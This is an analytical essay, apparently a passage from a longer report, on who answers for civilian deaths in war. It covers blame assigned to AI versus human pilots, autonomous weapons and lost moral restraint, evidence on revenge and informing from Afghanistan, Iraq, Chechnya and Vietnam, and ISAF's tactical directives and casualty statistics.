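Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's story on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Some read that a human pilot had bombed the surrendering soldiers, and others that an AI pilot had done so. Participants judged the act equally wrong in both versions. They held the general who had sent the aircraft more responsible when the pilot was an AI, but less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. Many also assigned a good deal of moral responsibility to the AI. On average, the responsibility they assigned to the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions.

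Participants had therefore moved some of the blame from a person to a machine. A machine cannot resign, apologise or press for a new rule, so blaming it may have no effect on later attacks. Kneer and Christen also warn that the people in charge might protect themselves by encouraging the public to blame the software. They cite an experiment in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. But their own story described a deliberate war crime, and people may judge an honest misidentification differently.

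Blame can discourage caution. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which a drone pilot could launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. A pilot who expects that reaction has a reason to launch, so more public blame for human decisions would not necessarily protect civilians.

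### When killing becomes routine

In *Violence without Moral Restraint* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Hatred did not seem to him a sufficient explanation, so he looked for conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions. He identified three:

- Authorisation: people obey a legitimate authority and stop treating the decision as their own.
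- Routinisation: they divide the work into small, repeated tasks, which leave few occasions to ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanisation: they come to see the victims as less than human. Kelman thought that the killers lose something too, because they cease to act on their own values.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) argues that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators defer to a machine that seems more competent than they are. Programmers, commanders and operators each handle part of a technical process, and none of them has to face the decision to kill. The software reduces people to data that either match a category or don't. Proponents hope that machines will prevent crimes of rage, but Renic and Schwarz point out that calm, organised people have committed many of the worst atrocities.

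The history they trace runs from colonial wars to the Nazi camps, though they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. In Vietnam, US leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave troops a reason to treat any Vietnamese person in ordinary dark clothing as an enemy. In the later US drone campaigns, standards for choosing targets slipped as strikes became routine. President Barack Obama said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

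People carried out all of these killings, so the history shows that keeping people in the process can be a weak safeguard, not that autonomy causes the loss of restraint. Renic and Schwarz accept this and claim only that autonomous weapons would speed up an old problem.

The drone campaigns support their argument better than the comparison with the Nazis does. They note that the officials who made policy dehumanised the targets more than the crews did, and that many crews found the killing intimate and distressing. An autonomous weapon would remove the crews, who saw the victims and were the most likely to object, and keep the officials, who mostly handled names and numbers.

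Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, adds that soldiers learn moral judgement through practice and would lose it if machines made the decisions. This loss is a prediction, and nobody has measured it. *Tools of war and virtue* looks for moral judgement in institutions, examining whether the people who run them have the knowledge and incentives to notice a moral problem. Even a conscientious operator may never see one such problem, the total harm from many attacks that are each acceptable on their own.

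Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people remain answerable. The ethicist Deane Baker argues that such weapons carry out the intentions of those who use them, and Heller argues that they merely follow human targeting rules. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because engineers train modern systems on data and cannot fully predict how those systems will behave. That unpredictability is a good reason to hold people responsible for using such weapons, not to excuse them. The more serious problem is that someone can be answerable in principle without ever having to explain anything in practice. People made every important decision in the Kabul strike, and none of them faced discipline.

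### Deciding in advance who must answer

To answer for an attack, someone has to explain their decision to a person with the power to demand changes. Arkin has proposed software that imitates guilt, but a weapon cannot do this. A force can decide before it activates a weapon who will do so if civilians die. One possible division follows what each person controlled:

| Person | What they chose | What they should have to explain |
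|---|---|---|
| Commander who activated the weapon | Area, period and type of target | Why they expected few civilians to be there or to resemble the target |
| Operator who supervised it | Whether to stop an attack | What they saw, and whether they had time to act |
| Official who approved it for service | Tests and limits on use | Whether the tests covered conditions like those of the attack |
| Designers | Training data and the confidence needed to attack | Which errors they knew about and whom they told |

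Recording these names takes little effort. Some commanders may refuse to sign for a weapon they do not understand, and the force would then have to forgo some attacks, which might save civilians. The list must not stop at the operator, who had the fewest choices and is the easiest to find. It also should not become so long that everybody can blame somebody else, so one senior officer has to answer for the whole attack.

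A reviewer can check whether anybody really answers for harm by looking at past cases:

- Reports give "system error" as the cause but do not name the person who chose the system's settings.
- Commanders and designers never receive the casualty assessments for attacks that they made possible.
- Several crew members are distressed about the same kind of strike, and medical staff treat them, but nobody reviews the strikes.
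- The force admits mistakes only after journalists have published them. If it admitted 20 mistakes in a year and reporters had exposed 18 of them first, its own staff are either missing the harm or keeping quiet about it.

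## Whether commanders have reason to change

Commanders who feel no guilt and fear no inquiry may still have practical reasons to avoid killing civilians. Relatives of the dead may join the enemy. Neighbours who used to report roadside bombs may stop. An allied government may restrict operations on its territory, and voters at home may turn against the war. If commanders notice these effects, a force could correct its methods out of self-interest alone. Researchers have mostly studied revenge and informing, and have found that the effects vary widely between wars. In Chechnya, for example, shelling villages seems to have reduced rebel attacks.

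### Revenge in Afghanistan

Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, describes how US forces in the Afghan mountains made an enemy of a famous veteran of the war against the Soviets. He had supported the American presence in his district until a personal rival gave US troops false information about him. They hunted him, and he began an insurrection that Kolenda, who commanded a task force there, was still fighting in 2007. Elders told the Americans that when women and children were killed or wounded, the men felt bound by honour to take revenge. The veteran stopped fighting about six months later, after US troops had worked with the elders.

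Stories like this cannot show how common the reaction is, because people who were angry but stayed at home go unrecorded. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) looks for a wider pattern. For Afghanistan, it uses the NATO-led force's records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties between January 2009 and March 2010, and compares districts with similar past trends in violence. After a typical incident, in which the force killed or wounded two civilians, an average-sized district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. Harm in other districts had no such effect, which suggests local revenge more than general outrage. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) summarises the rise as lasting from six weeks to six months.

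A rise of six attacks would matter even to a commander who cared only about winning. Suppose that a strike on a bomb-making team would prevent four attacks over six weeks (an invented number), but has an even chance of causing a typical civilian incident. On average, the strike would cause ½ × 6 = 3 extra attacks, offsetting three of the four it prevented. If the civilian harm were certain, the strike would lead to two more attacks than it prevented. But the estimate of six is only an average, and a military offensive could have caused both the civilian casualties and the later violence. Matching districts on their past trends reduces that problem but does not remove it.

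In Iraq, Condra, Felter and colleagues found little evidence of a similar lasting rise. They concluded that insurgents recruit differently in different wars. Many Afghan fighters lived near the families who had suffered, so a bereaved relative could easily find a group to join. Iraq's war was more urban and sectarian, and its armed groups may have depended less on local grievances against foreign troops. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and two countries are too few to test them.

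### Who gets the blame, and who stops informing

Civilians can also affect a war without joining it. A resident who knows where insurgents have buried a bomb can report it or keep quiet. If more people keep quiet, attacks can increase within days, even if the insurgents gain no recruits.

*Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro, 2014) summarises Shapiro's research with Condra on which side bears the consequences of civilian deaths. Their 2012 study of Iraq from 2004 to 2009 found that insurgent attacks rose soon after coalition forces killed civilians and fell when insurgents killed civilians. The earlier study of Iraq had found no lasting rise in attacks. The two findings are compatible because people can withhold information for a short time without taking up arms.

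Existing loyalties affected how people assigned blame for civilian deaths. In Sunni areas, where the insurgency had the most support, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians. In mixed areas, attacks did not rise after the coalition killed civilians. A commander in a mixed area might therefore have seen no increase in attacks after a strike that killed a family.

That study inferred from the pattern of attacks that people had changed what they told the coalition. Shaver and Shapiro (2016) checked this more directly in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, using declassified counts of tips to coalition forces. The data cover the thirteen Iraqi provinces with substantial violence, over about sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008. The number of tips fell after government forces killed civilians by accident and rose after insurgents killed civilians.

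The tip counts do not measure how useful each tip was. The casualty figures came from press reports, so they probably omit deaths in places reporters could not reach. The study also had no data on what people told the insurgents. Even so, a count of tips is a much more direct measure of cooperation than a count of attacks.

Some of the evidence from Afghanistan is similar. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues found that Afghans gave the security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians. But Dell and Querubin cite a study by Lyall, Blair and Imai in which Afghans harmed by foreign or government forces became more supportive of the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did not have an equal and opposite effect. These findings could both be true, since a family might report a Taliban bomb without coming to like the foreigners. One reason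 for the imbalance, Reid suggests in *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*, is that Afghans expected brutality from the Taliban but not from armies that boasted of precise weapons.

### Shelling that reduced attacks in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, tested whether such violence provokes revenge, using the war in Chechnya, where revenge seemed especially likely. Russian artillery repeatedly hit villages there between 2000 and 2005. Most of the shells came from a base at Shali, which fired at irregular times and places, without waiting for any sign of rebels, to make it dangerous for them to move. Most of the rest came from a base at Khankala, where soldiers fired by accident or while drunk. Lyall argued that the villages were therefore hit almost at random.

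Lyall paired the village hit in each of 159 strikes with a similar village that was not shelled in the same period. The matching took account of population, poverty, altitude, religious tradition, the presence of a Russian garrison, which rebel commander was active there, and recent rebel attacks and Russian search operations. For example, Russian artillery shelled the small mountain village of Sharo-Argun on 5 June 2005, killing one person. Its match was Guni, another poor mountain village in the same commander's territory. There had been no rebel attack or search operation in either village in the previous 90 days.

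| Average rebel attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages left alone | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks were becoming rarer everywhere, so the comparison subtracts the change in the villages left alone:

−0.61 − (−0.10) = −0.51

That is a fall of about 24 per cent from the 2.11 attacks before the shelling. Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militia members. The same shelling killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. A Russian commander who judged results only by attacks on Russian forces would have had a reason to continue.

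The shelling may not have been as random as Lyall assumed. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) expresses doubt that an army's "harassment" fire is ever truly random. The matching covers the most obvious reasons gunners might have had to avoid certain villages, but if they also acted on information only they had, the comparison could mislead.

Lyall also checked whether the rebels had simply moved. Attacks did not increase in villages within five kilometres of the shelled ones, compared with villages near those that were not shelled. But the rebels also took hostages and sent suicide bombers, and a count of attacks on nearby villages would not include revenge taken in a distant city. It would also not include revenge taken a year later, though the first attack after a strike, if there was one, usually came within two weeks.

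The study does not establish why attacks fell. Villagers may have pressed the rebels to leave to stop the shelling, or the shelling may have made it harder for rebels to move and get supplies. Lyall calls such shelling morally abhorrent and a war crime, and points out that Russia never tried to win people over, so nobody can say whether that would have reduced attacks further. The result does contradict the claim that indiscriminate violence always fails to reduce insurgent attacks.

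### How a computer scored Vietnamese hamlets

In Vietnam, bombing had the opposite effect, and the United States did not correct its policy despite collecting an enormous amount of data. From 1969, US advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet, some monthly and others quarterly. A computer turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Air force planners used the grade, along with information such as enemy movements, to decide where to bomb.

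The computer first grouped most of the questions into 19 subjects. For each subject, it estimated the probability that the hamlet deserved each grade, awarded five points for an A down to one for an E, and calculated the average. A hamlet with a 51 per cent chance of being an A and a 49 per cent chance of being a B scored

0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 4 = 4.51

The computer rounded this to 5, an A. If the two probabilities were reversed, the score would be 4.49, which would round to 4, a B. The computer then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. A trivial difference in the answers could therefore change the grade planners saw, and they never saw the unrounded scores.

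Dell and Querubin rebuilt those scores from surviving computer tapes and compared hamlets just above and just below each boundary. The hamlets had been alike before the computer graded them. Over the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a boundary than in those just above it, against an average of 28 per cent. In a 1969 trial, the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, and the grades had no effect on bombing. Nor did the grades affect where ground troops went. The later differences between the hamlets must therefore have come from the bombing or from chance.

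Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. An average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the probability that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the average probability was 38 per cent. These squads consisted of local people, so fighters arriving from elsewhere cannot fully explain the rise. The probability of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points. Bombing also weakened the South Vietnamese government, and the probability that a village's authorities collected taxes fell by 25 points.

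The estimates are imprecise. The rise in guerrilla squads could plausibly have been from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates also describe hamlets whose grade changed the decision to bomb, not places where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target and would have bombed anyway. However, a separate comparison gives a similar result. Hamlets just inside the area run by the US Marines, who put small units in villages and used less firepower, suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than hamlets just across the boundary in the US Army's area. Other differences between the two services may have contributed.

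The scoring system made the mistake worse because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made more bombing likely. Planners used the grade to measure how much a hamlet needed bombing, but the grade was partly a result of earlier bombing, and the calculation didn't include whether the last attack had helped.

The answers to the 169 questions could have revealed the problem, because they recorded both nearby bombing and Viet Cong activity. But a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would have been easy to dismiss, since planners chose to bomb insecure places, where insurgents were naturally more active. They needed to compare the bombed hamlets with similar ones they had not bombed, and the rounding had accidentally provided some. Nobody seems to have looked for them during the war. When heavy firepower failed to end the war quickly, military leaders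 argued that they had not used enough of it.

Vietnam and Chechnya may have had such different results because the insurgencies differed in strength. The Viet Cong had political organisers in many villages and could turn anger into recruits, while the Chechen rebels shrank from at least 10,000 fighters to fewer than 1,000 by 2005. If that is the reason, retaliation deters a force least when its enemy is already losing. Differences in timing do not explain the results, because security around the bombed Vietnamese hamlets had already worsened in the following quarter, a period about as long as Lyall's 90 days.

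### Allies, critics and voters

An allied government can object more effectively than a grieving family if the foreign force needs its bases or consent. Kolenda and Reid helped write a 2016 report on Afghanistan, based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, including former president Hamid Karzai. It found that civilian harm had badly strained relations between the two governments and weakened the legitimacy of both the US mission and the Afghan government. The report expressed "high confidence" in the finding about legitimacy, according to War on the Rocks. Such interviews are good evidence of what leaders believed, but they cannot show how much better relations would have been with fewer deaths. Several of the people interviewed had also helped design the reforms the report praises.

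Karzai's government also complained for years with little success. Complaints carry less weight when the ally making them depends on foreign troops to survive. US leaders had begun to recognise the damage in 2007, but by Kolenda's count international forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, more than in any other year of the war.

Voters respond to deaths in war, but the clearest evidence concerns their own country's soldiers. In *Losing on the Home Front*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues used surveys from eight NATO countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that soldiers' deaths increased public demand for withdrawal. When deaths coincided with a major sporting event, the press covered them less and demand for withdrawal rose less. The timing of these events was unrelated to the deaths, so the comparison suggests that coverage itself changed opinion.

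Pressure from voters can therefore increase the danger to civilians. A government that worries mainly about its own soldiers may replace patrols with air strikes, which protect its troops but make it harder to see who is in a building. Autonomous weapons could reduce military deaths further and remove one of the main reasons voters pay attention to a war.

Reporting on civilian deaths can still force a military to admit them, as it did after the Kabul drone strike. The Intercept (2022) describes another case, a 2019 air strike in Baghuz, Syria, that killed up to 64 noncombatants and that the military concealed until the New York Times exposed it. The Intercept also reports that for years the Pentagon reopened cases mainly because journalists and campaigners pushed it to. But the evidence that outside pressure changes how a force attacks is weaker.

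Suhrke, a researcher at the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, studied air strikes in Afghanistan in *From Principle to Practice*. Suhrke concluded that the US military made serious efforts to reduce civilian casualties only when its doctrine came to emphasise winning the population's support. Political and humanitarian organisations had long demanded more openness and clearer responsibility, but their demands had "little immediate, observable effect".

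The timing supports Suhrke. Critics had been complaining for years before General McChrystal's tactical directive of 2009, and the laws of war had not changed, but commanders had adopted a new theory of how to win. However, criticism and civilian deaths were both at a high point when the new doctrine took hold, so evidence from one war cannot separate the effects of the three. Outsiders also influenced the reforms in ways that are hard to see from a distance. Kolenda recalls that Reid, then at Human Rights Watch, and other campaigners worked with McChrystal's staff on recommendations. They had evidence and proposals ready when a commander wanted them. Preparing such material may be the most that critics can do while a force sees no military benefit in listening.

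The US programme of 2022 and 2023 is a partial counterexample to Suhrke's argument. The Pentagon adopted it after leaving Afghanistan, when it no longer needed Afghan villagers' support, and press investigations were an important cause. The programme's end in 2025 fits the argument better, because a new administration could drop it without losing anything it considered necessary for victory. Suhrke still regards demands for accountability as central, because nothing better is available.

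### When no population has to be won over

In a war between states, an attacker may have no troops among the people it bombs, no need for their tips and no allied government to offend. The rules on whom it may shoot can also be looser. According to War on the Rocks, troops may lawfully attack members of a "declared hostile force" without first seeing a hostile act or intention. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US troops received extra guidance on judging intent because they had been killing farmers and people in their homes by mistake.

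Commanders still have some self-interested reasons to reduce civilian harm. A force that mistakes a family for a group of fighters wastes a weapon and leaves the real fighters alive, so any commander has a reason to fix misidentification, especially when precise weapons are scarce. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) likewise argues that US forces found ways to protect civilians without becoming less effective, though they applied them inconsistently. But the argument from self-interest doesn't cover people who die beside a genuine target, because from a purely military point of view that attack worked.

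A force acting in its own interest can also learn to do more harm. If a force told a targeting system to reduce attacks on its own troops and gave it Lyall's data from Chechnya, the system could recommend shelling villages.

A reviewer can find out which practical reasons to change still apply to a particular force. If most no longer apply, the reviewer should expect commanders to change their targeting little out of self-interest.

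| Reason to change | What it depends on | Sign that it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revenge | Survivors can reach the force or join fighters who can | The force attacks from far away, or its enemy is collapsing |
| Need for informants | Residents know who the fighters are and can report them safely | Nearly all target information comes from sensors and intercepted signals |
| An ally's objections | The force needs the ally's bases or consent | The ally could not survive without the force |
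| Opinion at home | Reporters can reach the victims, and voters care about them | Officials discuss only their own side's casualties |
| Wasted attacks | Somebody checks whether the intended target was hit | Commanders measure success by the number of strikes |

Where these reasons are weak, protection for civilians has to come from the law, from orders that treat civilian deaths as bad in themselves, or from political leaders who insist on it. Commanders will be tempted to relax such orders whenever restraint seems to put them at a disadvantage, so the orders are more secure if no officer can cancel them alone during a campaign.

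## Rewriting the rules and checking the result

The best-documented attempt to write such orders took place in Afghanistan. From 2007, commanders of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) issued a series of tactical directives to reduce the number of civilians their troops killed. By 2012 that number had fallen by roughly two-thirds. The directives and the attention commanders gave them probably caused much of the decline, but part of it had other causes, and some of the harm shifted from air strikes to other kinds of operation.

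General Dan McNeill's June 2007 directive contained most of the ideas in later versions. In it, he told troops not to enter homes uninvited and restricted air strikes and artillery fire on compounds, the walled groups of buildings where many Afghan families live. Three disastrous air strikes over the next two years led his successors to rewrite the directive.

### Azizabad, Farah and Kunduz

Early on 22 August 2008, US and Afghan troops entered Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan, pursuing a Taliban commander. They came under fire and called in a gunship. *Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022), which draws on interviews with more than twenty members of the coalition, reports that the attack used 82 howitzer rounds and a 500-pound bomb. ISAF first announced that it had killed 30 militants and no civilians, then admitted to five civilian deaths. UN investigators found evidence of about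 90 civilian deaths, including 60 children. After phone video of the bodies appeared, a US inquiry concluded that 33 civilians had died. The Taliban commander had escaped, and according to The Nation, several of the dead men had worked as guards for the US military.

On 4 May 2009, US aircraft bombed the village of Granai in Farah province after a battle between the Taliban and Afghan forces. Most or all of the fighters had apparently left by then, and families were sheltering in the buildings. One aircraft, a B-1 bomber, had to turn away from its target to make a long approach, and its crew lost sight of what they had identified. US investigators counted 26 dead civilians but accepted there might have been more. The UN counted at least 64, and the Afghan defence ministry counted 140.

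Four months later, insurgents in Kunduz province hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck. Villagers came with cans to collect the fuel. At about two in the morning on 4 September, on the orders of German officers, US jets dropped a 500-pound bomb on each tanker. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* reports about 30 civilian deaths, while the UN counted 74, many of them children.

| Order | Air strikes and artillery | Other changes |
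|---|---|---|
| June 2007, McNeill | On a compound only if fire or an imminent threat came from it, and troops had no other way to protect themselves and accomplish the mission | Knock before entering homes, and report exceptions |
| September 2008, McKiernan, after Azizabad | Only if troops had no other way to protect themselves | Acknowledge civilian deaths, from the village up to the national government |
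| July 2009, McChrystal, after Farah | On a compound only under effective fire and with no other way to save coalition lives, after considering withdrawal | Assess the damage after every air strike or artillery attack |
| October 2009, after Kunduz | New definition of "troops in contact", to stop units from wrongly claiming self-defence | |
| August 2010, Petraeus | Outside self-defence and pre-planned strikes, only after confirming that no civilians were present | No extra restrictions without the ISAF commander's approval |

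The most important change in 2008 was removing a few words about the mission. Under McNeill's version, a commander could argue that only a bomb would kill the fighters in a house, but that was no longer a sufficient reason under McKiernan's. McChrystal went further and required troops to consider leaving, which meant letting some fighters get away.

The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* criticizes the guidance because it "chased" lessons from individual incidents, usually ones with many deaths or a lot of publicity. At Kunduz, for example, a rule about houses did not protect a crowd around a truck. But it made sense to start with houses. From 2007 to mid-2009, air attacks that harmed civilians at or beside a compound killed an average of ten civilians, compared with one for attacks that harmed civilians elsewhere. After mid-2009, most of the targets in air attacks that harmed civilians were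 people or vehicles.

The wording of the 2009 directive explains only part of this change. One officer told the study's team that the successive versions were "practically the same". But McChrystal raised civilian deaths in daily briefings and kept questioning subordinates about them. He thought a directive was only a start, and that troops believed it because he came back to it so often. The study concludes that this attention may have mattered more than the text. A force that copied McChrystal's directive without his persistence might therefore get much less from it.

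When General David Petraeus took over in July 2010, some subordinate commanders had added restrictions of their own. One Army brigade required a senior officer at an operations centre to approve every weapon that an aircraft dropped. Petraeus stopped such additions and placed more emphasis on the right of self-defence. He also tightened the rules by requiring confirmation that no civilians were present, at targets like the tankers at Kunduz as well as at houses, though people often describe his changes as a loosening.

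### Warning shots at checkpoints

The directives did much less to protect Afghans who drove towards soldiers. When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, for example, troops follow a series of steps called escalation of force, which runs from a signal or warning to lethal fire. In the first half of 2010, escalation of force became the largest cause of the civilian casualties that ISAF inflicted.

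The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* examined 43 such incidents from January to May 2010. Only four began with a clearly hostile act. In the rest, soldiers were trying to find out whether somebody was dangerous, and they often decided that a person who didn't obey was. Many Afghans did not understand the signals, which differed between regions and even between patrols. Canadian troops planned to stop cars with green lasers, but when they asked some local people about the idea shortly before issuing them, the Afghans were confused because green means go.

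ISAF also ordered ground troops to stop firing warning shots, and some aircrews at first thought the ban applied to them too. The headquarters for southern Afghanistan believed the ban increased civilian casualties, because soldiers no longer had a step between giving a signal and shooting to hit. It may have been right, but troop numbers and operations were also growing, which meant more encounters on the roads.

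A later article, *Recounting the Dead*, cites a 50 per cent fall in casualties from escalation of force after ISAF adapted its directives. This is consistent with the earlier rise, since the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* stops in mid-2010 and casualties could have fallen afterwards. But neither figure is adjusted for the number of cars that soldiers stopped, so casualties could have halved because soldiers handled each car better or because they ran half as many checkpoints.

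### From a spreadsheet to training

To correct a rule, commanders need to know which kinds of operation harm civilians. A month before Azizabad, ISAF ordered units to report any allegation within two hours, send more details eight hours later and recommend within another 72 hours whether to investigate. Information still arrived late or wrong, so McKiernan set up the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, which began as two people in the operations centre in Kabul. They kept one spreadsheet with the time and date of each attack, the type of operation, the unit and any deaths.

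According to Gregory, the cell's first purpose was to protect ISAF's reputation. When someone alleged that a strike had killed civilians, officials could look up whether any unit had fired there. The records could also reveal patterns, but at first the cell had too few analysts to find them. In February 2010, McChrystal was still asking whether civilian casualties were connected with particular units, or with how long a unit had been in Afghanistan, and nobody could tell him.

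McChrystal introduced stricter rules that required units to send a first report as soon as an engagement ended and an assessment of the facts, the response and any lessons within nine days. In 2011 ISAF expanded the cell into the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, under a colonel. Gregory credits General John Allen with this change, while *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) credits Allen's predecessor, Petraeus.

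The new team studied particular weapons and types of operation. A working group discussed the findings and made recommendations to a board under ISAF's deputy commander. These recommendations could lead to new orders or tactics. The team then checked whether units complied and whether the change had helped. The process gave the people who found a pattern a regular way to reach someone who could issue an order.

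The records were useful, for example, in revealing that military convoys had killed or injured 199 civilians in road accidents between 2008 and 2010. McChrystal ordered troops to drive more considerately, and Allen issued further guidance when accidents increased again. Officials also worked out the safest angle for a warning shot and checked whether the walls of local houses would stop a bullet.

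Some findings changed training as well as orders. Before 2009, this training was often a briefing by military lawyers on the law and the rules of engagement, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis. In later courses, soldiers practised making decisions in exercises based on real incidents. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were "tracked" in Afghanistan* confirms that the team's data influenced training before deployment. Allen also used the figures to identify units that were not following his instructions, and sometimes sent a whole group back for retraining.

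These comparisons can mislead. A unit that reports few casualties may be careful, or it may not be looking for them. The results also depend on who is counted as a civilian. On a 2010 briefing slide that Gregory reproduces, only women and children counted as civilian casualties, which would leave out a male farmer shot in a field. That measure would overstate the effect of a rule that protected families at home and show no effect from one that protected men at work.

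The system also depended on commanders continuing to want it. By 2018, ISAF's successor had cut the team's staff, and reports were piling up. That year, coalition aircraft dropped more than 7,362 bombs, and at least 536 civilians died in air attacks.

### How far did deaths fall?

Kolenda writes that the reforms had reduced civilian deaths caused by ISAF by 69 per cent by 2012, which is the most quoted result. Other figures for roughly the same period measure different things.

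| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by ISAF | 2008 to 2012 | Down 69% |
| Civilians killed by ISAF and Afghan government forces together | 2008 to 2013 | Down about 60% |
| Those forces' share of all civilian deaths | 2008 to 2012 | From 39% to 9% |
| Civilians killed from the air | 2008 to 2014 | From 552 to 104, down 81% |
| Chance that a ground engagement involving ISAF led to a civilian casualty incident for which it was responsible | 2008 to 2014 | Down about 80% |

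The baseline for the 69 per cent improvement is uncertain. Kolenda attributes the 828 deaths of 2008, 39 per cent of that year's total, to international forces alone. In one passage of the longer report, Kolenda and colleagues attribute the same 39 per cent to all pro-government forces, including Afghan ones. If Afghan troops caused some of those deaths, ISAF's baseline was lower and its improvement was smaller than 69 per cent.

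The fall in the share of deaths is the least informative result, because it also depends on how many civilians the Taliban killed. Suppose a force kills 100 civilians and its enemy kills 150, so the force is responsible for 40 per cent of the deaths. If the enemy then kills 300, the force's share drops to 25 per cent even though it still kills 100. Something like this happened in Afghanistan, where total civilian casualties kept rising through 2014, mainly because of the insurgents.

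### Checking the fall in deaths from the air

A reader can test the effect of a new rule in four steps: set a baseline, count the harm per operation, compare the periods before and after, and look for harm that has moved elsewhere. Air strikes are the best case to try, because Kolenda and colleagues list civilian deaths and the number of sorties (flights by one aircraft) that released at least one weapon. The last column shows civilian deaths per such sortie.

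| Year | Civilian deaths | Sorties that released a weapon | Deaths per 100 such sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 359 | 2,050 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 171 | 2,517 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 187 | 2,678 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 126 | 1,975 | 6.4 |
| 2013 | 118 | 1,407 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 104 | 1,136 | 9.2 |

The baseline has to be 2009, since there is no matching sortie figure for 2008. In 2010, aircraft attacked more often but killed fewer than half as many civilians. If the death rate had stayed the same, the expected number of deaths in 2010 would have been

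2,517 × 359 ÷ 2,050 ≈ 441

The actual number was 171, or 270 fewer. A reduction in air attacks cannot explain that, because there was none.

Deaths fell by another 45 between 2010 and 2012, mostly because there were fewer sorties. At the 2010 rate of deaths per sortie, that reduction alone would have lowered deaths by about 37. Reid writes that civilian casualties fell through 2013 even while ISAF's troop numbers and operations increased, but for air attacks this holds only until 2011. After 2012, deaths continued to fall while the rate rose by more than 40%. A commander who looked only at the yearly total would have missed that each attack was becoming more dangerous to civilians.

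The improvement in 2010 may also be partly due to chance. Commanders tend to rewrite rules after an unusually bad period, and such a period is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they do. By the UN's counts, the attacks in Farah and Kunduz together killed at least 138 civilians in 2009. Without those two attacks, the 2009 rate would be about 10.8 instead of 17.5, and the fall in 2010 would be 37 per cent instead of 61. That is still a substantial fall, and the test is harsh, because it excludes the kind of disaster the directives were supposed to prevent but keeps the killings in Uruzgan in the 2010 figure.

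The yearly figure for 2009 also combines months before and after McChrystal's directive, which came out in the middle of that year. The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* avoids this problem by comparing the first six months of 2009 with the same months of 2010, which also allows for the quieter winters. Civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about half. Casualties from fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 per cent, but those from helicopters fell by only 30 per cent, mainly because of the Uruzgan strike.

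Undiscovered deaths would distort the comparison only if observers missed a larger share of deaths in one year than in another. That could have happened as the fighting moved, but only a very large change in that share would produce the whole fall.

### Did the harm move elsewhere?

Civilian casualties from air attacks fell, but those from checkpoints and ground fire rose, and the total number that ISAF caused stayed roughly level from the start of 2009 to mid-2010. Because the force was growing quickly, casualties fell relative to the number of troops and operations, which was a real improvement in how the force fought.

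Night raids also increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. A raid usually endangers fewer people than a large bomb, but soldiers may break into the wrong house or detain the wrong man, and a count of deaths doesn't include those harms. In surveys in 2011 and 2012, more than three-quarters of Afghans still said they feared encountering international forces.

The handover to Afghan forces is a more serious rival explanation. By September 2012 the Afghan government was leading more than 80 per cent of security operations, according to a timeline in Science (2014). A force that carries out fewer operations will kill fewer civilians, but its successor may kill them instead. The handover could explain part of ISAF's improvement in 2012, but hardly the sharp fall in civilian deaths from air attacks in 2010, when the number of foreign troops was still rising. Civilian deaths caused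 by ISAF and Afghan government forces together also fell by about 60 per cent between 2008 and 2013, so the harm had not simply passed from one to the other.

Working alongside Afghan troops may also have reduced civilian harm. Over four months in 2010, harmful incidents were about three times as likely when ISAF operated alone as when Afghan forces took part. Afghan soldiers could talk to local people and recognise ordinary behaviour. But ISAF may have taken Afghan soldiers mainly on easier missions, so the comparison does not show how many lives they saved.

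The later figures are worse. In the first half of 2014, UNAMA's *2014 Mid-Year Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2014), from the UN mission in Afghanistan, attributed 9 per cent of civilian casualties to pro-government forces, and nearly all of those to Afghan ones. Casualties caused by pro-government forces rose by 51 per cent from 2013 to 2014 and by another 28 per cent in 2015:

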